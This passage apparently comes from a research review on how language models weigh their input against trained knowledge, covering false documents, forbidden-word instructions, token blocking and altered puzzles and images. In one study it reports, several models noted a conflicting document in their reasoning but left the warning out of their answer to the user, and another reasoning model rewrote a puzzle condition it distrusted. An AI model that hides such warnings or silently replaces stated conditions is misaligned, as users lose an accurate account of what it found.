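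The drop in the middle column is harder to interpret. The paper attributes it to the model's own answer being in the conversation. As support, it cites a version in which a single message told the model what it had said before and then gave the false sentence, which GPT-5.5 still followed 98.2% of the time. But only the longer conversation warned that a new source disagreed. This warning may have caused part of the drop, and the study has no condition to separate the two effects. DeepSeek's low figure also doesn't mean that it mostly kept its own answer, because it gave neither answer in another 25.5% of cases.

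The subject's fame made a difference when the model had answered first. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer for 94.6% of the least viewed subjects and 71.0% of the most viewed ones. (The paper's discussion of safety mistakenly gives 94.6% as the figure for famous facts.) Claude's rates were 95.3% and 71.7%, Llama's were 84.6% and 53.8%, and Gemini's hardly changed. The study also used the number of revisions to each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, as a rough sign of how settled the facts were, but this number did not help predict the models' answers.

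The paper uses these results to argue that earlier researchers disagreed because they studied different situations. When the model sees only one document, the document's quality matters most. When the model's own answer is also an option, how well it learned the fact matters most. When the task specifies a source, the instruction determines which source the model uses. The claim about instructions has strong support, but the claim about document quality rests on the older studies, since every false sentence in this experiment had the same confident style.

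### Thirty-one models and five ways of asking

In September 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues repeated a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick. The original tested two families of small models on world capitals. The new version covered 31 models with up to 32 billion weights and added facts about athletes, books, companies and official languages.

Larger models gave the memory answer more often. Over all the facts, the rank correlation between model size and the share of memory answers was 0.53, where 1 would mean that every larger model gave a higher share. The correlation was about 0.8 for facts that the smallest models mostly didn't know, such as the authors of books and the founders of companies, but only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, which most of the models knew. Much of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from larger models knowing more of the facts.

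The researchers also changed "The capital of Poland is London" to "The capital of Poland is not London", and did the same for other countries. The smallest Pythia model preferred the wrong city 96% of the time after the original sentence and 97% after the negated one, so it was apparently just repeating a city from the prompt rather than following what the prompt said. For the largest Pythia model, the rate dropped from 51% to 9%.

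Post-training had no consistent effect on how often models gave the memory answer. Compared with the versions that had only been pretrained, the post-trained Qwen3 models gave it 12.7 percentage points less often on average. The Instruct versions of Ministral-3, which Mistral trained to follow instructions, gave it 20.9 points more often, while the Reasoning versions gave it 5 points less often. On questions about authors alone, post-training lowered the rate by 59.8 points for Qwen3-8B, and Instruct training raised it by 61.6 points for the 8B Ministral-3 model.

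The researchers also put a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question. This raised the preference for the false capital from 29% to 93% in a mid-sized Pythia model, but lowered it by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 points in the smallest pretrained Ministral-3. Nobody has a good explanation for these opposite effects. True statements about the capitals of other countries had a steadier effect, making the false answer less common in nearly all sizes of Pythia.

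Wording had the largest effect. The experiment used five phrasings, including the question-and-answer format and the "Of course" version, which moved Qwen3-14B from 0% to 95% memory answers. Qwen3-32B moved similarly, from 2.1% to 95.2%, while the older GPT-2 models moved by only 7 to 16 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the largest swing as 80 points, but the body gives 95. The figure of 95 is correct for the full set of 31 models, and the 80 appears to come from a test on the Pythia models alone.

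One plausible reason is that "Of course, the capital of Poland is" resembles the start of an ordinary sentence, which would usually continue with the truth in training text, while the question-and-answer format resembles a comprehension test. The experiment left out the special markers that normally surround a user's message so that all models would receive the same text. Its figures for post-trained models may therefore not match how those models behave in chat.

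### How a speaker expresses a false belief

Fouilhé and colleagues mostly kept the false statement the same and changed what followed it. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, varied how the statement was expressed. They took 3,462 facts and expressed a false version of each in 19 ways, with ten templates each. After each statement they asked two yes–no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one. A model counted as persuaded only if it rejected the true answer and accepted the false one. For each model, they left out facts it got wrong without the statement. They also left out two of their 18 models because those models got too few of the facts right.

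On average across the remaining models, the most persuasive statements included ones addressed to a child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London") and reminders ("Remember that London is the capital of France"). Formal language, emotional appeals and appeals to an authority, such as an atlas, were also more persuasive than average. Adding "definitely" had no significant effect, although confident wording was more persuasive for yes–no questions in the 2024 study that introduced the persuasion score.

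The least persuasive forms included statements with "might be", reports of what somebody's brother believes, and counterfactuals such as "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France". None of these asserts that London is the capital of France, so the low scores partly reflect correct reading. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was among the persuasive forms, but a person who says this normally wants the listener to treat it as true for the moment.

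The averages also hide large differences between models. Most Qwen models followed nearly every kind of statement, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not follow most of them after it was trained to follow instructions.

### Which results survive a change of template

Several experiments have found an effect of fame. Xie and colleagues found it when models saw passages for both answers: GPT-4's memorisation ratio reached 80% for the most popular subjects. The three-regime study found it when models had answered first and when they were told to use their own knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues found it in a little over half of their models. The effect tends to disappear when a prompt makes nearly all answers the same. GPT-5.5 followed almost every lone false sentence, and Qwen3-14B gave the memory answer only about 1% of the time in the question-and-answer format, so fame could make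 little difference in either case. This doesn't explain every exception, since the pretrained version of Qwen3-14B gave the memory answer 20% to 32% of the time and still showed no effect of fame.

There is stronger evidence that models follow a longer supporting passage more often than a bare false statement. Fouilhé and colleagues compared the two in all 31 models, and the longer passage raised the share of answers that followed the context in every one, by between 1 and 57 percentage points. Xie and colleagues' test with a bare statement on one side also supports this, with different models and multiple-choice answers.

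The effect of size holds within some model families but can't be extrapolated to today's chatbots. Longpre and colleagues found that larger models followed false statements less, and Du and colleagues found the same in the Llama and Gemma families but not in post-trained Qwen3 models. Three of the leading models of 2026 accepted a lone false sentence at least 97% of the time. They would have ignored almost every document if the trend that Longpre and colleagues saw in models of up to 11 billion weights had continued.

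Post-training can make a model either more or less likely to follow false statements in its input. Du and colleagues found that it usually made models follow them less, but Qwen3-8B followed them 18 points more. That fits the Qwen results of Fouilhé and colleagues, so the difference between developers may be real. It probably depends on the examples each developer trains on.

No single percentage describes how strongly language models follow a document that contradicts what they learned in training. Comparisons that keep the prompt fixed are more reliable, but even these can reverse between model families, as the comparison using the plant-cell paragraph did.

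### Longer documents and realistic tasks

When an experiment contradicts a known fact with a single sentence, the model has almost no evidence of the sentence's reliability, because it comes with no author or argument. Such experiments also can't show whether a model would detect a plausible error in the middle of a report. Most of them use only false sentences, so they can't show whether the model would treat true and false sentences differently.

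*Task Matters* used whole passages and varied how believable they were. One question was about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model believes that a boulder made the grooves, a passage that attributes them to the pull of Mars's gravity is a plausible contradiction, while one about a dance party is an implausible contradiction. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. It gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage was an implausible contradiction and 33.7% when it was a plausible one.

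This differs sharply from the three-regime study, in which GPT-5.5 followed a similar instruction and gave the false answer only 6.1% of the time. The passages may not be the only cause, because the models and prompts differed and the prompt with the single false sentence also included a warning about errors. The plausible passages in *Task Matters* also came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so GPT-5.2 failed to follow its instructions but did not necessarily replace a true answer with a false one. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that an instruction that works against one false sentence will also work against a convincing page.

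GPT-5.2 also had trouble with the reverse instruction, which was to answer only from the passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage was implausible than when it agreed with the model's memory. The conflict hardly affected accuracy when the task was only to copy out the sentence that contained the answer, so a model can evidently find a claim in a text and still fail to use it in an answer.

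All of these experiments measure which answer the model chose, but a user who supplies a faulty document may care more about getting a warning. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested whether five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, give one. They used 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that all five models could reliably answer. Another model turned a wrong answer to each question into a social-media post, an encyclopedia article and a scientific article.

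In a multiple-choice test with the encyclopedia version, the models mostly adopted the false answer, most often in psychology. Across this test and two comparison sets of questions, they pointed out the conflict in only about a third of their responses. Gemini and the two models with public weights mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user, so anyone who read only the explanation would have missed some of the warnings.

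The researchers then put the documents into ordinary requests, such as updating a personal blog or drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the false claim, while Claude was more likely to refuse. A memorisation ratio doesn't capture either response. Only these two models became more reluctant when the finished text would reach people who might rely on it.

Plausibility mattered here too. The models flagged nearly all of the least believable documents but only about a quarter of the most believable ones, which users are also least likely to catch. The same five models rated plausibility, and no doctors or economists checked the ratings, so an expert might immediately see that a document all five rated as believable is wrong.

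## Experiments with forbidden words

An instruction to exclude something differs from other input in three ways. It usually doesn't give the model an alternative to write, whereas a document that contradicts a known fact does. It has to name the thing to avoid, which puts the forbidden word into the input, where attention heads can pick it up. And people mostly write such instructions when they expect the thing to appear, so the instruction has to overcome a strong prior.

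Instructions about what not to do are common. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) analyzed prompts that programmers had written into their software and found at least one such instruction in about 31% of them.

### Semantic pressure

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) measured how the chance that a model uses a forbidden word depends on the strength of the prior. The experiment used 2,500 prompts with a natural one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___" or "Spill the ___". Rana kept a prompt only if another model, GPT-6-luna, gave the intended answer without being shown that answer.

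Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received two versions of each prompt. Both asked for exactly one English word, and the second also told the model not to use the natural answer, for example "Paris". Rana sampled 16 answers to the second version of each prompt, 40,000 in total.

Semantic pressure, written P₀, is the probability that the model's answer starts with the target word when nothing forbids it:

P₀ = Σᵥ p(v | prompt) × p(the word ends | prompt, v)

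The sum runs over the spellings v of the word, such as "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS", each with and without a space in front. The second factor leaves out longer words, such as "Parisian". Semantic pressure is therefore the prior for one particular word. Rana fitted this curve to the 40,000 answers:

probability of a violation = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For P₀ = 0.1 the sum in brackets is −2.67, and the curve gives about 6%. For P₀ = 0.9 it is −0.47, which gives about 39%. The table compares the curve at the middle of each range with the violations that Rana observed.

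| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Curve at the middle of the range | Observed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 6% | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 11% | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 17% | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 27% | 22% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 39% | 44% |

The curve describes averages fairly well but predicts little about a single prompt, since some prompts with high pressure never produced the forbidden word and others nearly always did. The ban clearly has an effect, roughly halving the rate in the top group, where the model would otherwise use the word at least 80% of the time.

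The 44% figure is probably much too high for ordinary use, because a one-word answer leaves the model almost no alternatives to the forbidden word. If it has to name the capital of France in one word and can't write "Paris", it can't answer correctly. Some violations may therefore come from a preference for answering correctly over following the instruction.

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested longer answers in *One Token Away from Collapse*. They asked seven models, including the same Qwen model, for explanations and advice without commas, bullet points or the word "the". The models obeyed most of these bans over 90% of the time, even though ordinary English prose uses commas and "the" often.

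### When the instruction raises the probability

Rana also computed P₁, the probability of the word with the ban in place. The suppression, P₀ − P₁, is how far the ban lowers that probability. A prompt counted as a failure if the model, always choosing the most probable token, used the forbidden word. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes.

At high pressure (0.8 or more), the instruction lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on average in successes and by 0.19 in failures. Some of this gap follows from the definition, because a word has to stay probable to count as a failure.

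The definition can't explain what happened at low pressure (below 0.2). In the 62 failures there, the instruction raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. In the 942 successes it lowered the probability by only 0.02, because there was little to lower. These effects almost cancel out across all the low-pressure prompts, so forbidding a word that the model was unlikely to use had almost no benefit on average, and in a few cases it led the model to use the word.

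One explanation is priming, in which mentioning a word makes the model more likely to use it. In this experiment, the mention may also have worked as a hint, because every forbidden word was an answer that a stronger model had found by itself. If Qwen gave the word a low probability, it may have been unable to produce the answer until the instruction revealed it.

Across all pressure levels, the instruction raised the word's probability in 27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes, or about 16% of all prompts. In another 40% of failures, it lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to prevent the failure. In the remaining third, the probability changed little. So priming occurs in this model, but in most failures the instruction suppressed the word too little.

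Rana also tested a second possible sign of priming: whether the model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not". It did so in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern does not explain the failures. The first version of the paper lacked the comparison with successes and contained several calculation errors. Rana has since rerun all the experiments, so summaries of the first version are unreliable.

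### The last six layers

Rana used the logit lens to see where the instruction takes effect. This method applies the model's final step to the running total after each layer, showing which token would be most probable if the computation stopped there. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The forbidden word's probability stayed near zero until layer 22, and it differed between failures and successes only after that. For high-pressure prompts, the word's final probability without the ban was 0.94 in failures and 0.93 in successes. With the ban, it was 0.86 in failures and 0.22 in successes.

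In the last layer, the feed-forward part added 12.4 logits to the forbidden word's score in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. The feed-forward difference of 2.7 logits would make the word about 15 times as probable relative to a token whose score stayed the same.

Rana then intervened in the computation for 250 prompts that contained the ban. At the position where the answer begins, Rana replaced the running total after a single layer with the total from a run without the ban. Replacing it at layers up to 17 made no difference. In successes, the replacement raised the banned word's probability by at most 0.07 after layers 24 and 25, but by 0.24 after layer 26 and 0.38 after layer 27. The increase at layer 27 is expected, because no layers remain after it and the replacement simply restores the output of the run without the ban.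 The jump between layers 25 and 26 suggests that the last two layers do most of the suppression.

In failures, the same replacement lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15 at layer 24, so the instruction had already promoted the word by that layer. But these 250 prompts came in equal numbers from each pressure level, so they heavily overrepresent low-pressure failures, where priming is typical, compared with the full set.

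### The white bear

Ironic rebound is the psychological finding that people who try not to think of something, such as a white bear, may think of it more. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for the same effect in nine models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. A typical prompt asks for a text about farm animals and adds "Do not mention sheep". Up to 1,024 tokens of distractor text follow. This text is either about the topic, grammatical but nearly empty of content, or repetitive. The researchers then measured the probability of "sheep" as the next token.

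They compared this probability with its average after the longest distractors, on the assumption that the instruction had worn off by then:

rebound = log₂ p(word after this distractor) − average log₂ p(word after the longest distractors)

One unit, or bit, means that the word is twice as probable. Every model except GPT-OSS-20B showed clear rebound soon after the instruction. Distractors about the topic generally produced the strongest rebound and repetitive ones the weakest. In the paper's table, the effect had fallen to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the distractors in all but one of the 27 combinations of model and distractor. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that rebound grows with longer distractors.

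This method can't separate the effect of "do not" from the effect of mentioning sheep. A model is likely to give the word "sheep" a higher probability when it has just appeared in the input than when it appeared a thousand tokens earlier, whatever the sentence around it means. The study's neutral prompts don't control for this, because they omit the forbidden word as well as the instruction. A fairer control would mention sheep without forbidding the word.

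The study also measured probabilities rather than written answers, as Mann and colleagues acknowledge. A word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand has rebounded by ten bits, but it would still hardly ever appear in an answer.

To find the source of the rebound, the researchers switched off the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. The model has over 1,000 heads, but 15 to 20 of them typically accounted for at least 80% of the effect. The heads that most strongly promoted the forbidden word were in layers 12 to 17 of 32, and later layers mattered less.

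Rana instead found the difference in the last six layers, mostly in the feed-forward layers. The two studies used different models, and their methods detect different things. Switching off a head shows its total effect, including anything that later layers do with its output. Rana's logit calculation counts only what each part adds directly to the final score, and the replacements were all at one position. Both studies could be right if a middle-layer head passes on information that a late feed-forward layer turns into a high score. Nobody has run both tests on one model, so this is a guess.

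Studies disagree about priming mostly because they use different baselines. Rana compared each prompt with the same prompt without the ban, and found that the forbidden word was more probable with the ban in about one case in six. Mann and colleagues compared early positions with late ones and found rebound nearly everywhere.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, included the missing control. They trained probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's internal activity, and applied them to prompts that asked for a concept, forbade it or didn't mention it. In all three models they tested, the concept was easiest to detect when the prompt asked for it, harder when the prompt forbade it, and hardest when the prompt didn't mention it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the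 same order for models that were told to think, or not to think, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums" while writing a sentence.

A model can carry a trace of a forbidden concept internally without the trace affecting its text. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that answers written under a ban were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers to prompts that didn't mention it. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. The researchers also reported that no answer broke a ban, but this result is less certain because they removed answers containing the forbidden concept from at least part of the analysis.

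The evidence that bans backfire in written text is thin. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbots on conversations designed to lead to a forbidden topic. The small model OpenHermes-7B brought up the topic in 33% of its replies without a ban and 36% with one. The 13B version's rate was 34% with or without the ban. The stronger models mostly obeyed the ban, which lowered the rate from 33% to 25% for Llama-2-13B-Chat and from 33% to 13% for GPT-4.

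### Three ways to enforce a ban

The party game Taboo is a convenient test of instructions to avoid certain words. A player describes a target word without using the forbidden words listed on a card, and the others try to guess it. A description can obey the rules and still not help them guess. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave 194 Italian Taboo cards to Gemma-3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B and compared several ways to enforce the ban.

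The first was a prompt that listed the forbidden words and also ruled out words with the same root. The second was token blocking, in which the program that runs the model prevents it from choosing certain tokens. One version blocked from the start every token that might begin a forbidden word. The other let the model write freely, checked each finished word, and went back to replace any that were forbidden.

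The third method altered the model's internal representations. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They found the feature most active for each forbidden word and pushed the model's activity away from these features at every token. The prompt for this method didn't mention the forbidden words.

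The table shows how many descriptions followed all the rules, including the obvious one against using the target word itself.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, no reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Blocking from the start | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Checking each word and going back | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
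| Altering internal representations | 55.7% | – | – |

Banning words with a plain instruction in the prompt worked well, especially when GPT-OSS could reason before it answered. With reasoning, the instruction did better than blocking tokens, because blocked models used the target word more often. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS used the target word in 3.1% of descriptions when the ban was in the prompt and in 17.5% when the program blocked tokens. The prompts never explicitly told the models to avoid the target word, which was probably the next most likely word once the obvious related words were unavailable.

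The researchers also asked eight people to guess the targets. They guessed 38% correctly from descriptions written under token blocking, 31% when the method altered internal representations, and 23% when the ban was in the prompt. Candussio and colleagues suggest that models given the ban as an instruction become too cautious and write vague descriptions. The number of guesses was small, but all three rates are far below the 85% people achieved with descriptions that other people had taken time to write.

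Altering internal representations also caused about 45% of the descriptions to switch out of Italian, most often into English, French or Spanish. An English translation of a forbidden Italian word would probably pass the program's check for Italian roots, so even the 55.7% figure may be too high.

### Saying what is wanted instead

Rana recommends leaving out the forbidden word and describing what the answer should contain, for example by asking for general geographic terms instead of banning "Paris", but didn't test this. If the results for low-pressure prompts carry over to other models, the approach should prevent the failures caused by naming the word. It can't do much about the larger group of failures, in which the prior is too strong.

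*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared positive and negative wordings of rules about exact counts, not forbidden words. One "avoid" wording lowered compliance by 20.5 percentage points compared with the positive wording, but another made little difference. A positive wording that put the required number later in the sentence lowered compliance by 18.2 points, and in that comparison the first "avoid" wording was only 2.9 points worse. Most of the apparent harm from negative wording may therefore come from sentence length and word order.

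*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) gives some support for positive instructions in a different task. Models had to write out reasoning towards an answer they had already seen, and giving them a plan to follow worked better than telling them not to reveal the answer. The paper explains this by analogy with ironic rebound, but a plan gives the model useful information that a ban doesn't, which could also explain the result.

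Adding a positive alternative to a ban doesn't always help. Castricato and colleagues told their chatbots both what to avoid and what to discuss instead, and the untrained OpenHermes models still brought up the forbidden topic as often as before. There are also bans that no positive description can replace. "Use sunflower seeds" is a good instruction for pesto, but it doesn't rule out a garnish of walnuts, and someone with an allergy needs the ban as well. (Tests of excluded ingredients in real recipes raise further problems.)

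### Why a blocked word leaves its synonyms

Token blocking sets a token's logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero. Softmax then divides that token's share among the others in proportion to their existing probabilities. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the next word in a pesto recipe is "pine" with probability 80%, "walnuts" with 12%, "pignoli", another name for pine nuts, with 5%, and "sunflower" with 3%. After the program blocks "pine", "walnuts" rises to 60%, "pignoli" to 25% and "sunflower" to 15%, so the next word will still name a nut 85% of the time. Blocking removes one way of writing an idea but doesn't change the weights or the input that made the idea likely.

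*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which translation models got around bans by using slightly different spellings or related word forms. Those can be blocked too, but the list grows quickly and starts to block words that aren't forbidden. For example, "catatonic" may consist of the tokens "cat" and "atonic", and blocking the first token also blocks "cat" and every other word that starts with that token. The forbidden phrase on one Taboo card, *per la miseria*, contains the Italian words for "for" and "the", and the program blocked 2,171 tokens because of it.

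Paech and colleagues let the model finish a forbidden word or phrase before they intervene. Their program then goes back to the first token of that expression, lowers the token's probability and samples again. They tested this on Gemma-3-12B with a list of 8,000 overused expressions, such as "voice barely above a whisper". The program removed all of them without making the writing worse, whereas ordinary token blocking lowered a quality score from about 68 to 28 out of 100. Backtracking slowed text generation by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list.

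The method also allows a soft ban, which lets a forbidden word through if there is no good alternative. If "tapestry" is banned and someone asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, a soft ban is better than a strict one because the essay can still mention tapestry. A soft ban would be wrong for a user who bans ingredients because of a nut allergy, since that ban should have no exceptions.

### Checking afterwards and training

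A program can also check the finished answer and ask for another if it contains a forbidden word. This works best when violations are due to chance. But in Rana's high-pressure failures, the word's average probability was still 0.86, and a word with that probability appears in all five of five attempts almost half the time (0.86⁵ ≈ 0.47). Like blocking, this check also misses "pignoli" unless somebody put it on the list.

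Retries help even less when there are many rules. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models up to 12 rules at a time, including forbidden words and letters. Once there were seven rules, the best model, GPT-5.5, broke at least one in more than half of its answers. Letting models correct their answers, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the number of rules they could follow by only one or two.

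Rewriting has a different advantage: it may preserve more of the content. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that answers written under a trivial ban, such as no commas, kept about half of the factual claims in the unrestricted answers. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote freely and then rewrote its answer to obey the ban, the result was 96% as long as the original, compared with 49% when it answered under the ban from the start. But the rewriting prompt also included an instruction to stay comprehensive, which the single-step prompt lacked, so that instruction may account for some of the gain.

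Training can make models better at obeying bans in general. Castricato and colleagues had a model write conversations in which a chatbot mentions a forbidden topic, then rewrite the last reply without it. They trained two OpenHermes models on 162,000 conversations to prefer the rewritten reply. When a topic was banned, the smaller model's rate of mentioning it fell from 36% to 17%, and the larger model's fell from 34% to 15%, close to GPT-4's 13%. Without a ban, the trained models brought up the same topics about as often as before, so they had learned to follow the instruction, not just to avoid certain subjects. The researchers didn't test bans on whole categories, such as all nuts.

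Developers can instead train a particular habit out of a model. Paech and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B against their lists of expressions, and the model then used those expressions 83% to 92% less often, with little loss of quality. The same method reduced their use by only 66% in Llama-3.3-70B.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which developers used both training and an instruction to suppress certain words. While training ChatGPT to have an optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about goblins and similar creatures, and the habit spread to answers without that personality. The company removed the reward and filtered such words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it had the habit too. The developers added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins when the model is used in Codex, OpenAI's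 coding tool.

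## Experiments with altered puzzles, images and software libraries

Changing one detail of something familiar, such as a famous riddle or a picture of a dog, can make a model's input conflict with its training, even when the input contains no false document or ban. Researchers give a model the original and the changed version, and check whether it gives the familiar answer to both.

In these experiments, the correct answer is often less open to dispute than when a document contradicts a known fact. What a model learned in training is good reason to doubt the sentence "London is the capital of Poland." But if an edited picture shows a dog with five legs, the correct count is five, even though dogs normally have four.

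### Puzzles with one condition changed

In a classic problem about rabbits, a newborn pair takes a month to mature and then produces another pair every month, so the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...). Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, made the rabbits permanently infertile. The number of rabbits then never changes, and a model that answered straight away got this right. A reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers, treated the condition as trivial, reinterpreted the infertility as temporary and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

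Jang and colleagues wrote 80 such questions from ten classic puzzles and another 84 from competition mathematics. For the mathematics questions, a language model proposed five altered versions of each of 220 problems. The researchers then used a second model and a human expert to remove versions that contradicted themselves, had no solution or kept the old answer. Only 84 of the 1,100 versions remained.

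They also wanted to know whether a model that gave the wrong answer had missed the change. Another language model therefore read the first 15 paragraphs of each piece of reasoning and judged whether they reflected the changed condition. This gives two figures:

noticing rate = answers that reflect the change / all answers

accuracy after noticing = correct answers that reflect the change / all answers that reflect the change

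The table shows the results on the 80 puzzles for four models that can work with or without extended reasoning.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Noticing rate | Accuracy after noticing | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | off | 84% | 74% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 96% | 38% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | off | 86% | 74% | 65% |
| Qwen3-235B | on | 97% | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | off | 89% | 80% | 73% |
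| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | on | 80% | 66% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | off | 94% | 70% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | on | 94% | 69% | 66% |

With reasoning, both Qwen models' answers reflected the change more often, but the models solved far fewer puzzles. About 59% of Qwen3-32B's answers reflected the change and were still wrong, compared with about 22% without reasoning. Overlooking the change therefore can't explain most of its errors with reasoning. Gemini's results were nearly the same with and without reasoning, so extended reasoning doesn't necessarily cause this problem.

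The noticing rate is only as reliable as the judge, which needs to be able to read a model's reasoning. The judge put o4-mini's rate at just 40%, perhaps because OpenAI doesn't show users that model's full reasoning.

The researchers also compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. When a reasoning model went wrong, its paragraphs increasingly resembled the original solution. This comparison shows where the reasoning went wrong but not why, since reasoning that ends in Fibonacci numbers is bound to contain paragraphs about them.

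One puzzle included an explicit statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (the classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs). In its reasoning, the model treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. Jang and colleagues call this "input distrust". Such distrust can be reasonable, since a person asked how many infertile rabbits there will be in a year might also suspect a mistake. But the model should have answered the question as written and mentioned the doubt, instead of replacing the condition.

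If distrust is the problem, telling the model that the question contains no errors should help. The researchers tried three versions of this hint on Qwen3-32B. The best one raised accuracy on altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 30% to 43%, while accuracy on the original problems stayed about the same (73% and 76%). The researchers stress that the model remained rigid, but the gain is sizeable, though uncertain because there were only 34 altered problems. The hint also told the model to follow the instructions, so reduced distrust may not explain the whole gain.

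When the researchers forced an answer after 2,000 tokens of reasoning, accuracy rose from 30% to 51% on the altered AIME problems but fell from 73% to 29% on the originals. Using this remedy therefore requires knowing in advance whether a problem has been altered.

### Riddles that models half remember

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Recall*, wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known riddles and logic puzzles and gave them to 11 models. In one variant, set on a hot day in heavy rain, a man calls his dog from across a river, and the dog crosses without a bridge and without getting any fur wet. The usual answer, that the river is frozen, doesn't fit the hot weather, and the rain would soak any fur, so the dog presumably has none.

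The paper reports near-perfect accuracy on the original puzzles. On the variants, o3 solved 60%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%, Claude Sonnet 4 54% and GPT-4o 30%. The five models with public weights ranged from 22% for Mistral to 50% for Qwen. In many of the errors, the model gave a stock solution that no longer fitted the puzzle.

The bald dog also shows a weakness of these tests. A solver could defend other answers, and a wrong answer may come from the riddle's strangeness as much as from memory. The researchers tried to address this by rewriting 43 of the more open-ended variants to allow fewer answers. For instance, they turned the dog question into a choice between a frozen river and a bald dog.

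They also tried a prompt with explicit prohibitions, for example against using outside knowledge or making assumptions about missing information. This prompt raised the accuracy of the five public models by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, but four of them still solved fewer than 40% of the variants.

The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of reasoning. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues credit reasoning for o3's lead over GPT-4o. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o failed, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 failed. But the two models probably differ in much more than whether they reason first. Jang and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared results with reasoning switched on and off in a single model. They found effects ranging from none to very harmful.

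Both studies used models from May 2025 or earlier. Models have since become far better at mathematics, so these percentages are not estimates for current models. The Linguistics Olympiad experiment by Majmudar and Filatova used models from 2026, but it deleted information from the puzzles rather than changing it.

### Counting the legs in a picture

Newer evidence comes from vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. In a common design, a network called a vision encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, and the language model processes these together with the tokens of the question.

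Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They tested five then-leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. All five correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures, but they counted the altered animals' legs correctly only 2.12% of the time.

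The researchers also added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, removed stars from flags and took pieces off chessboards. Across all seven tasks, the models' average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar version. The models did little better on direct questions about altered pictures, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", which they answered correctly 25% of the time.

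One of the seven tasks used grids that no model could remember, because Vo and colleagues had just invented them. The number of circles or tally marks in each cell rose steadily towards the centre, except in one cell that the researchers had changed. Accuracy was only 22%, and 43% of the answers matched the number expected from the surrounding cells. So a model may fill in the expected number without any help from training, and some of the errors on animals and logos may have the same cause.

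The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the output of vision encoders to check whether the extra legs were too hard to see. The probe reached 95.26% accuracy on leg counting. The encoders' output therefore contained the information, but it must have had little effect on the answer.

This argument has two weaknesses. The first is that the two figures must come from different models, because a probe needs access to a model's internal activity, and outsiders don't have that access for any of the five models that averaged 2.12%. The second is that the researchers trained the probe for this one task, so its success doesn't prove that a language model could extract the same information.

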